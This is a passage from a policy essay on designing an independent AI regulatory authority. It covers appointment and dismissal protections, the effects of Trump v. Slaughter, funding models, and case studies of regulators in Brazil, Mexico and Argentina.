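Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite worry, that the President would control the regulator. In June the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left almost every federal agency answerable to the President. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) considers Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's for an office that could block a model's release, and a body like FINRA that would report to the Treasury. He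 concludes that each would answer to an official whom the President can fire at will. Sunstein's commission would have the same weakness. He thinks Congress probably can't make it independent, and suggests that the President might publicly promise not to remove its members without cause.

Gadinis proposes that an independent board write the standards and outside auditors verify compliance, as in accounting. The international accounting committee was founded in London in 1973, and the profession ran it for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 its standard-setters became full-time, left their firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments, but no other power.

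The accounting boards have been less insulated than this history suggests. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the international board skipped its normal consultation and let banks reclassify assets to avoid reporting losses. The American board loosened its own rules on valuing assets in April 2009, weeks after members of Congress demanded it at a hearing. Banks had wanted both changes, so the boards faced political interference and industry pressure at the same time.

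Gadinis also counts it as a strength that the EU's AI Act copied, almost intact, the systems that companies had built for themselves. Copying does not prove capture, as the earlier example of a developer's test procedure showed. But a board that starts from the companies' frameworks will need people who can identify what those frameworks leave out.

A private board would also depend on the President. The London committee reformed itself because the SEC could withhold recognition, and an AI board would likewise need an agency to recognise its standards and penalise companies that ignored them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, that agency too would answer to the President. The board could draft an audit standard with some independence from politics, but a presidential appointee would still decide whether companies had to follow it.

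## Appointing the heads and protecting the regulator from government

A government that controls who runs a regulator can change what "audit" and "high-risk" mean without amending the statute. Laws that set up regulators therefore usually limit how presidents and ministers choose the heads and when they can dismiss them. Together with a separate budget and staff, these limits make up a regulator's formal independence. Its practical independence is how far it decides without direction from government or industry, and the two often differ. Appointment rules guard mainly against political interference, and they do not stop a government from appointing someone who already shares the industry's outlook.

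### The usual protections and how governments get around them

Most designs begin with a board instead of a single head. One person can decide faster and can't shift blame to colleagues, but anyone who wants to influence the regulator has to win over only that person, compared with three people on a five-member board. A board protects less well when its chair has extra powers. In Brazil the chair sets the board's agenda, deals with the ministry and fills the senior staff posts, so a president who picks a friendly chair controls much of the regulator.

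Many laws let the president nominate members but require a chamber of the legislature to confirm them. Confirmation hearings can expose an unqualified nominee or an obvious conflict of interest if legislators look for them, but legislators may prefer to trade their votes for jobs for their allies. The law also has to provide for deadlock, and a careless provision can let the president bypass confirmation. In 2019 Mexico's Senate twice rejected President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's lists of candidates for the energy regulator. He then appointed the commissioners directly, as the law allowed.

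Fixed terms stop a new government from replacing everyone at once, especially if the terms end in different years. On a board of five with one five-year term ending each year, a new president who fills seats only as they fall vacant has to wait until the third year for a majority. The simplest way around this is to persuade members to leave early. Jordana and Ramió, in *Delegation, Presidential Regimes, and Latin American Regulatory Agencies*, compared the legal terms of the heads of telecommunications and finance regulators with the time they actually served, and found systematic early resignations. The possibility of a second term puts subtler pressure on members, because anyone who wants one has to please whoever grants it. Brazil at first banned second terms at its telecommunications agency, Anatel, but a 2000 law removed the ban.

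Most laws allow a member's dismissal only for a serious reason, such as a criminal conviction or proven misconduct, so that members can make unwelcome decisions without losing their jobs. Governments can weaken this protection by adding reasons. At Brazil's two health agencies, the president could also dismiss directors who missed the targets in a contract with the supervising ministry. A similar clause in an AI law would let a minister write lighter audits into the targets.

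Limits on dismissal protect only members already in office. A president can still weaken a board by nominating nobody until it lacks the quorum to decide anything, or by relying on acting members who have no fixed term. The law can let members stay until their successors take office, but then a president who likes a member need never nominate a successor. It can name senior staff as temporary substitutes, though they may try to please the president in the hope of a permanent seat. Or it can set a deadline after which someone else, such as a selection committee, makes the appointment. The deadline is probably the best remedy because a president who delays loses the choice, just as a strict default rule keeps developers from profiting from slow rulemaking.

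As a last protection, a dismissed member can go to court, and so can a regulator whose powers a ministry has taken over. Companies can also appeal against the regulator's rulings, which restrains arbitrary decisions but lets a rich company delay the ones it dislikes. Delay is a much bigger problem if rulings are suspended during appeals, a rule that Mexico's telephone companies exploited for years.

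### Brazil's early departures and empty seats

Brazil gave its ten federal agencies almost all of these protections. Directors served staggered terms of three to five years and needed the Senate's approval. At most agencies, they could lose office only if they resigned, received a final criminal conviction or were removed through disciplinary proceedings. *Os limites do desenho institucional* (De Bonis, 2016) follows the directors presidents appointed to these agencies between 1997 and 2014 to see how well the rules worked.

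Directors completed their terms 90 per cent of the time when the term fell within one presidency, 76 per cent when the presidency changed hands, and 67 per cent when it passed to a rival party, as it did from Fernando Henrique Cardoso to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in 2003. Of the nine agency chairs whose terms ran from Cardoso's presidency into Lula's, five finished, and Lula reappointed none. These figures somewhat overstate the pressure, because a third of the directors who left early at that handover resigned before Lula took office, perhaps expecting no support from him. Still, two-thirds of the directors stayed on under a president whose party had opposed the one that chose them, so the fixed terms had some effect.

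A crisis can completely override legal protections against dismissal. In September 2006 an airliner collided with a business jet over the Amazon, and in July 2007 another crashed on landing in São Paulo. The two accidents killed more than 300 people. Lula appointed a new defence minister, Nelson Jobim, who had no legal power to dismiss the directors of the civil aviation agency, Anac. The government pressed them to resign, and all five did between August and October. The last to leave, the agency's head Milton Zuanazzi, complained that the minister had been dismissing him daily through the media, and wrote that a government that wanted to end the agency's autonomy should first change the law. In 2009 investigators attributed the São Paulo crash mainly to an engine's disabled thrust reverser and the pilots' handling of the throttles.

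Zuanazzi was not very independent himself. He belonged to Lula's party and had previously run a state tourism department. De Bonis also notes that voters hold presidents responsible for everything the state does, which gives any president a reason to act when a regulator appears to have failed. An AI authority would face the same pressure from a president after a serious accident, perhaps before anyone knew whether its rules were at fault.

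Vacancies were a more routine problem. The agencies had complete boards 86 per cent of the time under Cardoso, 55 per cent under Lula and 49 per cent in the first term of his successor, Dilma Rousseff. The health regulator Anvisa had a full board in only 5 of the 48 months of that term. De Bonis found no proof that Lula and Rousseff deliberately left seats empty at agencies they disliked. Boards lost their quorum only seven times, and in five of those cases the government had recently withdrawn a nominee, probably because the Senate was about to reject the nomination.

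The Senate approved 193 of 208 nominations and rejected only three, which could mean that scrutiny was weak or that the president and senators struck bargains beforehand. One of the rejections shows what happens without a bargain. In 2011, after a corruption scandal, Rousseff replaced party appointees across the transport ministry with career officials. The following March, the Senate voted 36 to 31 against her nominee to lead the land transport agency. Within two weeks she issued a decree that let the transport minister name agency staff as acting directors whenever vacancies left the board without a quorum. Three acting directors took office two days later. Opposition parties challenged the decree, but a Supreme Court justice upheld it in 2013. The acting directors were career specialists and may well have known more about transport than the senators' preferred candidates, but they had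 no fixed terms to protect them.

A quarter of the 211 appointees belonged to a political party, as did 19 of the 50 chairs. Party membership was less common among Cardoso's appointees (17 per cent) than Lula's (30 per cent), but 48 per cent of Cardoso's appointees had worked for public or private companies in the sector they were to regulate, against 16 per cent of Lula's. Three presidencies are too few to establish a pattern, but each president seems to have recruited from the circles he knew. If a law barred party members from an AI authority's board and did nothing else, the seats might go to former employees of AI developers.

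Pacheco (2021), in *Autonomia das Agências Reguladoras*, scored the ten agencies on formal autonomy and on interference from 1997 to 2020. He based the first index on their legal protections and the second on board turnover, empty seats and budget freezes. Formal autonomy was high on average but only weakly related to interference, and Anvisa was the agency most exposed to interference.

In 2019 Congress tightened the rules by limiting directors to a single five-year term and having senior staff from a list drawn up in advance fill empty seats. Each substitute can serve for up to 180 days. This improves on Rousseff's decree because the substitutes are known before the vacancy arises. But it also makes vacancies less disruptive, so the president has less reason to fill them quickly. The data protection authority that Brazil's AI bill would put in charge started with less protection than the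 older agencies. It was part of the President's own office until 2022.

### What predicts formal independence

Scholars measure formal independence by reading the law. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, developed the usual method for Western Europe. It scores each regulator from 0 to 1 on questions about its head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and the extent of its powers, and averages the scores. On dismissal, for example, a law scores 1 if nobody can remove the head, 0.67 if removal requires a reason unrelated to policy, and 0 if the appointer can remove the head at its discretion. The scores allow comparisons between countries, but they cover only the protections written in law, not how those protections work in practice.

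Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, considers two reasons why a government would give up such power. It may want to make its promises to investors credible, or it may fear losing the next election and want to put its policies out of its rivals' reach. The first is the standard explanation for Latin America's regulators. If it were right, regulators of privatised industries should have the strongest protections.

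Pavón Mediano (2020), in *Agencies’ formal independence and credible commitment in the Latin American regulatory state*, tested this on an original database of 104 regulators in eight countries and 13 sectors. Democratisation and the number of veto players, meaning the institutions and parties whose agreement a government needs to change policy, significantly predicted a regulator's formal independence. Privatisation, openness to trade and vulnerability to international pressure did not. Regulators of utilities, such as electricity and water, were no more likely to be independent than other economic regulators.

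Studies of rich countries had found that formal independence and veto players substitute for each other. A government that can't easily change its policies is already credible, so it has less need of an independent regulator. In Latin America, the two occurred together. The countries where a single president or party could most easily break a promise therefore tended to have less independent regulators, even though investors there needed independent ones most. Levy and Spiller advised such countries to rely on rigid rules.

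De Bonis's history of the Brazilian agencies suggests why privatisation might fail to predict independence even if it mattered at the start. Brazil created its first three agencies, for electricity, telecommunications and oil, to reassure investors. Ministers and interest groups then copied the template for health, water and even film, where the agency mainly hands out subsidies and regulates little. Once the template has spread, privatised sectors no longer stand out. An AI law drafted from it might include fixed terms and Senate hearings whether or not anyone intended to respect them.

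Practice varies for reasons that legal indices don't capture. Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, studied telecommunications regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and concluded that these indices can give a partly distorted picture of how well a country keeps its commitments. Their measure combining law and actual practice was associated with wider telephone coverage.

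### Argentina's administrators

A government can keep a regulator independent in law while running it directly, as happened in Argentina. Privatisation began there in 1989, and Benedetti (2008), in *The political economy of regulatory stability in Argentina*, recalls a reasonable consensus at the time that the new arrangements would last. The laws of the early 1990s gave the gas and electricity regulators five-member boards with staggered five-year terms, and required the government to consult a congressional committee before appointing or removing a member.

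An economic collapse undid much of this. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the link between utility prices and the dollar, and the government froze tariffs, which left the regulators without their main task. In 2007, during a bribery investigation into pipeline contracts, the government removed the gas regulator's board and installed an administrator, known in Argentina as an *interventor*, for 180 days. It repeatedly renewed the arrangement for most of the next decade.

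An administrator holds all the board's powers but none of its protections, since the government can pick whomever it likes and replace that person at any time. Governments of opposite politics have used administrators. Alberto Fernández, a Peronist, put both the gas and the electricity regulators under administrators in 2020, and Javier Milei, a free-market libertarian, ordered the same in December 2023. Congress then approved merging the two regulators in 2024.

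Each government could point to an emergency or a scandal, and some of the reasons were genuine. Emergency powers in an AI statute would need a limit that Argentina's lacked in practice, such as an end date that only the legislature could extend, or a rule that the administrator can keep existing rules in force but not write new ones. Without the second limit, an administrator appointed for six months could define "high-risk" for years.

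### Mexico's telecommunications regulator

Mexico did more than any of its neighbours to protect a regulator, and then abolished it. The government sold the telephone monopoly, Telmex, to a group led by Carlos Slim in 1990, but created a regulator, Cofetel, only in 1996. Cofetel was part of the communications ministry, which kept the final say over licences. Its rulings were also easy to stop, because any company could bring an *amparo*, a constitutional suit in which a judge may suspend an official act until the case ends. A dispute over what Telmex could charge its rivals for connecting their calls might last for years while the old terms continued. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could no longer suspend Cofetel's decisions on connection charges.

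By then Slim's company, América Móvil, had about 80 per cent of Mexico's fixed lines and 70 per cent of its mobile customers. A 2012 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that high prices and lost use had cost the economy about $129 billion between 2005 and 2009. Cofetel's weakness benefited both the ministry, which kept its powers, and América Móvil, which kept its market. Political control and industry influence reinforced each other without any need for bribery or a secret deal.

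In 2013 Mexico's Congress amended the constitution to create the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), and gave the competition commission, Cofece, the same standing. Each had seven commissioners with staggered nine-year terms and no reappointment. Candidates sat an examination, and a committee drawn from the central bank and two other autonomous institutions sent the President a shortlist. The Senate had to confirm the President's choice by a two-thirds vote. Companies could still sue, but only in specialised courts, and judges could not suspend the IFT's decisions while a case was pending.

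The IFT used these powers quickly. In March 2014 it declared América Móvil the dominant operator and ordered it to share its towers and ducts and open its network to rivals on regulated terms. It later made Telmex move its wholesale network into a separate business. Over the first five years, telecommunications prices fell by more than a fifth, while overall consumer prices rose by about as much. Mobile broadband subscriptions grew by about 50 million between 2012 and 2016, and AT&T entered the market by buying two smaller operators. Some of this would have happened anyway, since mobile data became cheaper almost everywhere. América Móvil still had around six in ten mobile lines a decade later.

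The constitutional protection of the regulator from legislators helped the dominant company at least once. In 2014 Congress barred América Móvil from charging rivals for completing their calls, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2017 because the constitution left such charges to the IFT.

The OECD report *The governance of regulators in Latin America* used 2018 data to score the rules on independence, accountability and powers for 30 regulators in seven countries. The OECD rated Mexico's telecommunications regulator the strongest in its sector.

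López Obrador, who became president that December, thought the autonomous bodies were expensive and served private interests. At first he left seats unfilled, and from 2022 both the IFT and Cofece had only four of their seven commissioners. The Supreme Court ordered him to send nominees for Cofece. In February 2024 he proposed abolishing both regulators, along with several other bodies, and the June elections gave his coalition the votes to amend the constitution. Congress passed the amendment in November, under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum.

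An April 2025 bill would have given the IFT's powers to the government's new digital agency. After objections, a compromise law in July 2025 created the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT), whose five members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The CRT formally has technical independence, but it is part of the digital agency, whose head belongs to the cabinet. A new antimonopoly commission under the economy ministry took over from Cofece.

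The CRT began work in October 2025 with Norma Solano Rodríguez as chair. After its first year, a guest column in El Financiero's *1 año de la CRT* (2026) warned that poorly suited spectrum allocation rules could limit the number of bidders or leave frequencies unused. The commission has been consulting on an auction of 20-year rights in two bands. TeleSemana's *Operadores regionales mexicanos piden a la CRT revisar los lineamientos* (2026) reported small operators' objection that dividing the country into 242 areas would make them pay for cities they don't serve. One, with about 200 customers on the island of Cozumel, objected that its area also included the tourist centres on the mainland. So the commission is still hearing from companies outside the dominant group, but nobody knows yet how it would rule on a matter the cabinet cared about.

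### When strong protection invites abolition

Cofetel was a weak regulator and lasted 17 years, longer than the strong IFT, which lasted about 12. Perhaps a government that can steer a regulator doesn't need to abolish it. In Brazil, presidents could leave seats empty, appoint acting directors and press others to resign, and the agencies survived. Lula's government sent Congress a bill to increase ministerial control over them, but let it stall because of investors' reaction. De Bonis suggests that the difficulty of changing the law may encourage presidents to use informal methods. Mexico's rules blocked more of these methods, and the president's coalition eventually had the votes to remove the rules.

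The Mexican evidence only partly fits this explanation. The same amendment also abolished the energy regulator that López Obrador had filled with his own appointees in 2019, so defiance can't have been the only reason. He wanted fewer autonomous bodies in general. Without a majority large enough to amend the constitution, he would have had to keep the IFT, as he did for nearly six years. Strong legal protection makes interference harder, but a government that can overcome it may then remove the regulator and its protections at once.

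This matters for the design of an AI authority because the protections that worked best in Mexico were not the ones that most annoyed the government. The rule against suspending decisions during appeals restrained companies, so a president had little reason to object to it. It did more to prevent capture than the nine-year terms, and a legislature could copy it without putting the authority beyond political control. Judges would still need the power to suspend an order that would do irreversible damage, such as one forcing a developer to publish its model's inner workings. The nine-year terms protected commissioners who had few defenders outside the industry and the legal profession, since customers had no particular reason to credit the IFT for their lower phone costs.

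### The United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American federal commissions had many of these protections until 29 June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump removed the two Democratic members because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six Supreme Court justices held that the restriction violated the separation of powers. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

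Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives the executive power to one President, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President. His first example was the FTC's job of deciding what counts as "unfair or deceptive" acts. He wrote that working out such a statute through discretionary rules is "executive through and through". A commission that decided what "high-risk" meant would be doing the same work. The more an AI statute left to the commission, the clearer the President's power to dismiss its members would be.

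Roberts also argued that independence had never taken politics out of regulation. Officials whom the President can't remove tend to depend more on Congress, and voters can't tell whom to blame for those officials' decisions. In Brazil, senators blocked a nominee in a dispute over party appointments, which gives his argument some support. But he assumes that voters notice what regulators do. Few people would change their vote because a commissioner had left hiring software out of a risk tier, while the companies that made it would notice at once.

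Congress can still create an AI commission with several members, Senate confirmation and fixed terms. However, the President could end any term early. A President could dismiss a commissioner who refused to weaken an audit rule, but the replacement would still have to take public comment on the weaker rule and defend it in court. The limits in the statute therefore matter more, because they bind whoever holds the seat.

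In a concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch called for stricter enforcement of the limits on how much power Congress can give the executive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If the Court agreed, a law that simply told the commission to regulate "high-risk" AI could be invalid however Congress arranged the commission. This is one justice's opinion, but it gives Congress another reason to write the factors and minimum requirements into the law.

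The exceptions leave little room to protect an AI regulator. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the country's long tradition of independent monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that the Court also said Congress can't give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only distantly connected to that policy, which rules out housing an AI regulator there. The law firm adds that the status of lower-ranking officers and civil servants remains unsettled, so an AI authority's technical staff may also lose some of their protection.

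The ruling may leave a narrower option. One passage distinguishes executive power from work of "an investigative and informative nature" on behalf of Congress. Congress might therefore be able to set up a body that tested models and published the results, with members the President could not dismiss, as long as it issued no binding rules and brought no cases. The Court did not decide this. Such a body could not stop an appointee from writing a weak definition, but it could publish evidence that the definition missed dangerous systems. The ruling does not cover state regulators, such as New York's new AI office, because it concerns the President's power over federal officers.

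Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the decision makes private auditors more attractive. Before the decision, the main arguments for private auditors were that they could move quickly and pay for scarce specialists. Now they may also be the best remaining way to put some distance between the President and the daily supervision of AI companies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's proposal for an independent licensing body, which industry leaders endorsed in 2023, can no longer be adopted in its original form.

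As evidence, he cites the June export controls and the Defense Department's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain contract terms. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. So the legal limits on a President who targets one company are uncertain.

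Wilf-Townsend thinks an outside auditor would help because the government would deal with it only occasionally, when granting or reviewing a licence. Officials could not summarily dismiss its head. Its experts could also publicly assess claims that a model was too dangerous to release. He doesn't claim that this would bring full independence, or that full independence is desirable. The government would have to keep the final say and would still conduct national security reviews itself.

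The argument is stronger for checking compliance than for writing the rules. An auditor can report that a developer failed to run a required test, whatever the President would prefer. But someone must first decide which tests to require, and if that is a removable commissioner, the White House can change the standard that auditors apply. Letting the auditors set the standard would protect it from the President but give developers more influence over it, especially if they chose and paid the auditors. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a badly designed system of private auditors could be worse than a well-structured public agency. Auditors' licences could run longer than a presidential term, and the law could require a hearing before the government cancelled one. Together, these rules would make it harder for an administration to punish an auditor for an inconvenient report, though they would not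 protect the auditor from its customers.

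## Funding the regulator

A government can cut a regulator's budget even if it can't dismiss the regulator's head, and a company may pay part of the staff's salaries even if it has no say over appointments. The OECD's *Financial resources* draws on a 2021 survey of 57 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water. Half were funded entirely by fees, 28 per cent entirely by the national budget and 22 per cent by a mixture. The OECD doesn't recommend a single model and puts more weight on who decides the amount, how often, and whether anyone can take the money back afterwards.

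### Who gains leverage

Annual appropriations give the finance ministry and the legislators who vote on them leverage over a regulator. The staff of an AI authority might publish a strict draft definition of "audit" in June knowing that they must ask for next year's money in September. Nine in ten of the regulators surveyed received their budgets one year at a time. For more than a quarter, the budget authority could change the approved sum without asking the legislature. A multi-year budget weakens the link between any one ruling and the next payment. One-off supplements help less than they seem to, because they pay only for temporary staff, and the regulator soon has to hire again.

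Fees on regulated firms give the finance ministry less influence over the regulator, but they tie the regulator's income to how well the firms do. Most fees in the survey depended on revenue or activity, and the regulators that relied on them saw a downturn in the sector as a main threat. If a levy on revenue funded an AI authority, an order that kept a popular model off the market would also reduce the authority's income. A flat annual charge avoids this but burdens small developers more.

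Funding a regulator from fines gives leverage to whichever firm owes the most, because that firm can delay payment by appealing. It also gives the regulator a reason to pursue lucrative cases instead of dangerous ones. A new authority can't rely on fines for income either. Brazil's data protection authority, for example, concluded no penalty cases in 2025.

Donors influence what a regulator can measure. Inspectors at Brazil's petroleum agency, ANP, carry spectrometers that detect methanol in petrol, and ANP lists the devices among equipment donated by private industry and public bodies. Honest fuel distributors gain when inspectors catch a rival who adulterates fuel, so these donations probably strengthen enforcement. But a developer that gave an AI authority free computing power or its own testing software would be supplying the tools used to measure its own products.

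A regulator that borrows staff, offices or accountants from other public bodies gives those bodies leverage, because they can ask for these resources back. Even if they never use this leverage deliberately, the regulator's work suffers whenever a lender reorganises, as Brazil's data protection authority found in 2023.

### Setting the fee and approving the budget

Among the regulators that charged fees, 43 per cent set the level themselves and another 45 per cent proposed it to a legislature or ministry. Four in five followed a cost-recovery principle, under which fees should cover only the regulator's costs. The OECD warns against letting regulators set their own fees without outside oversight. It also sees a problem when ministers set the fee and the state owns companies in the sector.

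A fee fixed in law is the hardest for industry to renegotiate. Latvia has set its utility regulator's fee in legislation since 2017. Any surplus goes into an account that the regulator can draw on in a lean year. Once the account exceeds 25 per cent of annual fee revenue, the firms get the excess back as a discount. Companies can still lobby the Latvian parliament, but they can't bargain over the fee with the officials who write their rules. Albania's water regulator is more exposed. When a utility falls behind on its fees, the regulator meets its managers to try to agree a payment contract, and goes to court only if that fails. This avoids slow lawsuits, but it makes the regulator a creditor that needs the cooperation of a firm it also has to judge.

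Peru falls between the two. The cabinet office sets the fee that funds the telecommunications regulator, Osiptel. After an OECD review in 2018 recommended revising the fee regularly, Osiptel lobbied successfully for a law that raised it from 2022 and allowed a new review every three years. The OECD's *Progress Review of Peru's Telecommunications Regulator* welcomed the change but noted that the law gives no criteria or procedure for these reviews. Without them, operators could push for a lower fee at each review, and the cabinet office would have no standard to judge their arguments against. Osiptel also can't carry unspent money into the next year, so it can't build a reserve for bad years.

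The OECD scored 30 Latin American regulators of energy, electronic communications, rail, air transport and water in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru. It supplemented the scores with detailed reviews of single regulators, which examined cost-recovery fees and budget procedures. All the Brazilian and Costa Rican regulators were independent bodies, while in Colombia ministries regulated energy, communications, air transport and water. The OECD notes that the best-scoring regulator in every sector was independent, but this finding means less than it appears to because the scoring itself rewards independence.

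A later survey is more informative about who controls the money. According to the OECD, the executive could change an approved budget without the legislature's consent at 6 of 15 Latin American and Caribbean regulators (40 per cent), compared with 23 per cent of regulators in OECD countries. But 12 of the 15 (80 per cent) received an explanation of their budget from the body that set it, compared with 62 per cent in the OECD. The sample is small, but it suggests that regulators in the region are more likely than those in OECD countries to be told the reasons for their budget, though the budget is less secure once approved.

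### Fees that stay in the treasury

Fees don't guarantee a regulator's budget if the treasury collects them and decides how much to release. Of the fee-funded regulators in the 2021 survey, 38 per cent said that fee revenue could go to other purposes, usually the central budget. Most of those said this had happened several times in five years.

Brazil's electricity agency, ANEEL, is an extreme case of a regulator whose fee raises far more than its budget. Consumers pay the fee through their bills. It raised R$1.25 billion in 2024, and fines brought in another R$567 million, by ANEEL's figures. In June 2025 the newspaper Correio Braziliense reported that the fee would raise R$1.35 billion that year, 11 times the agency's budget (Gonçalves, 2025), which implies a budget of about R$123 million. The ratio probably exaggerates the gap, because ANEEL's charts compare the fee with discretionary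 spending, which leaves out the pay of permanent staff. But even a thousand specialists at the top of the federal pay scale would have cost only about R$350 million that year, so the treasury keeps most of the fee even after salaries are counted.

ANEEL told the Chamber of Deputies in November 2024 that cuts had affected its inspections, call centre and computer systems (ANEEL 2024). Ivan Camargo, an engineering professor at the University of Brasília, told Gonçalves that the 2025 cuts reduced the agency's capacity to work, but that government control over its budget was the more serious problem. ANEEL reports that it committed 99.8 per cent of its discretionary budget in 2025, so it had little room to absorb that year's cuts.

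The petroleum agency's funding has been shrinking for longer. After inflation, its discretionary budget fell from R$717 million in 2013 to R$134 million in 2024, according to ANP (2025). Congress approved R$140.6 million for 2025, and the government then withheld R$34.9 million of it, about a quarter.

ANP (2025) told a Senate committee that on 1 July it suspended its fuel-quality monitoring for 30 days, halved its survey of fuel prices, cut 41 outsourced jobs, ended an agreement with the navy and stopped signing non-essential contracts. It had already suspended the monitoring in November and December 2024. Inspectors use the monitoring to decide where to look. According to ANP's figures, 96.8 per cent of monitoring results in 2025 met the standard, against 73 per cent of inspection results, presumably because inspectors go where they expect trouble. An AI authority short of money would also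 be tempted to drop routine tests, since nobody would complain that they hadn't taken place. It would then have less idea which developers to investigate.

In *Manifesto pela revisão de cortes na ANP* (2025), fuel companies' trade associations asked the government to reverse the cuts. As with the cotton-dust standard, this support doesn't prove capture, since distributors who sell clean fuel have good reason to want inspectors. Correio Braziliense's *Corte pressiona agências e ameaça fiscalização* (2026) reported that in 2026 the government blocked about 18 per cent of the budgets of all federal regulators as part of a R$22.1 billion freeze, so the cuts don't look like punishment for a particular ruling. Across-the-board austerity is not political interference, but it still weakens inspection. The federal audit court (TCU) found in *Avaliação da Estrutura, Gestão e Resultados da Aneel, ANP,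 Aneel E ANM* (2025) that shortages of staff and money directly affected inspection and rulemaking at four agencies.

ANP has responded by moving the cost of monitoring onto the firms. It hired and paid the laboratories under the older system, but under the new one, already running in Goiás and the Federal District, fuel companies must contract a laboratory that ANP has accredited by tender. ANP still picks the laboratory, which limits the companies' influence over it. An AI authority without the money to run its own tests would face the same pressure to let developers pay, and might not keep the power to choose the tester.

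### Brazil's data protection authority

The nearest precedent for a new AI authority is Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, which the Senate's AI bill would also put in charge of AI. The president created it in December 2018 by provisional measure, which takes effect on signing but lapses unless Congress confirms it. The ANPD started work only in November 2020, when its first head took office. At first, its board could decide cases without anyone's approval, but the Presidency supplied its budget and administration, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It had 36 appointed posts and no staff of its own, so it borrowed everyone from other public bodies.

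Souza (2024), a member of the authority's staff since its early days, reports in *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* that it opened too late in 2020 to enter the 2021 budget, so it had no money of its own in its first full year. It began that year with 21 people. Borrowing a civil servant usually took six to eight months, and the authority used furniture that other public bodies no longer used.

Once it had money, the authority could commit little of it at first. Its first budget, in 2022, gave it R$38.1 million for discretionary spending, of which it committed 11 per cent. In 2023 it had R$36.8 million and committed about 15 per cent. Two people had handled all the purchasing in 2022, and as a new body the authority had to register with a series of government systems before it could buy anything. By the middle of 2024 the share committed had reached 49 per cent, largely because of a single agreement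 with the United Nations Development Programme.

In 2022 the authority became a legal entity separate from the Presidency, but it still relied on the Presidency for administration. In 2023 a new government attached it to the Ministry of Justice. Transferring the support services took almost six months and delayed projects and purchases, though nobody had objected to any of the authority's decisions. By 2024 it had 126 people, or 0.59 per million Brazilians, the lowest ratio among the countries Souza compared. The next lowest was Morocco's, at 1.33. Population is a crude measure of need, and Souza was arguing for more staff at her own workplace, but her spending figures come from the treasury's records.

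Another provisional measure turned the authority into a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and Law 15.352 confirmed the change in February 2026. The law created 200 permanent specialist posts. The annexes in the Diário Oficial da União (2026), the official gazette, show that the government created these and 18 senior posts and functions by converting 797 vacant administrative posts from the health and social security service. The ANPD has also had permission since 2024 to hire 213 people for up to five years, and expected them to arrive in 2026. It therefore wrote rules with borrowed staff for its first five years. Turnover was 27.6 per cent in 2025, within its lenient target of less than 35 per cent.

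The ANPD planned to complete two items on its regulatory agenda in 2025 and completed none. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) records how far each project had got by 30 June 2026. All nine projects in the table had carried over from the 2023–24 agenda.

| Subject of the rule or guide | Stage at 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as high-risk data processing | Final text waiting for the board |
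| Anonymising data | Final text waiting for the board, after a revision |
| Advice for religious organisations | Final text waiting for the board |
| People's rights over their data | Draft written; board had yet to decide on public consultation |
| Data sharing by public bodies | Consultation closed in December 2025; staff analysing the replies |
| Impact reports that companies must write | Staff finishing their analysis of the options |
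| AI and automated decisions | Staff writing the draft |
| Minimum security standards | Staff still analysing the options, two years after starting |
| Biometric data | Staff still defining the scope |

The guide to high-risk processing stems from a regulation of January 2022, so small firms have waited more than four years for the authority to explain the term. All 16 projects on the agenda that were due to have begun had started on time, but the board had given final approval to only one, a set of guidelines for national policy.

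The authority left most of its early budgets unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain these delays, but a shortage of staff explains some of them. Its remedy for 2026 is to strengthen the teams that write rules and investigate companies. Penalty cases also slowed, from an average of 474 days in 2023 to 609 in 2024.

But more staff would not have sped up the three finished guides that were waiting for the board. One director's term ended in November 2025, and the August 2026 report still listed four directors for five seats. The ANPD also had other priorities. A law on protecting children online gave it new duties in September 2025. By the following May, its staff had drafted guides on the law's scope and on age checks, while the AI project, which began in May 2024, still had no finished draft. Neither report contains evidence that companies caused the delays. If a legislature asked the ANPD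 to define high-risk AI, that work would join this queue, and any developer that preferred no definition would benefit from the delay without having to lobby for it.

### A levy on six developers

Suppose an AI authority wanted 200 specialists, the number of permanent posts that Brazil has given the ANPD. On the pay scale in force since April 2026, someone near the middle earns R$22,802 a month. With the thirteenth monthly payment that Brazilian public servants receive, 200 of them would cost about R$59 million a year. If pensions, support staff, offices and computing power cost roughly as much again, the total would be about R$120 million, or R$600,000 per specialist. Developers pay much more. Tripling the specialists' pay to compete would roughly double the total if other costs stayed the same.

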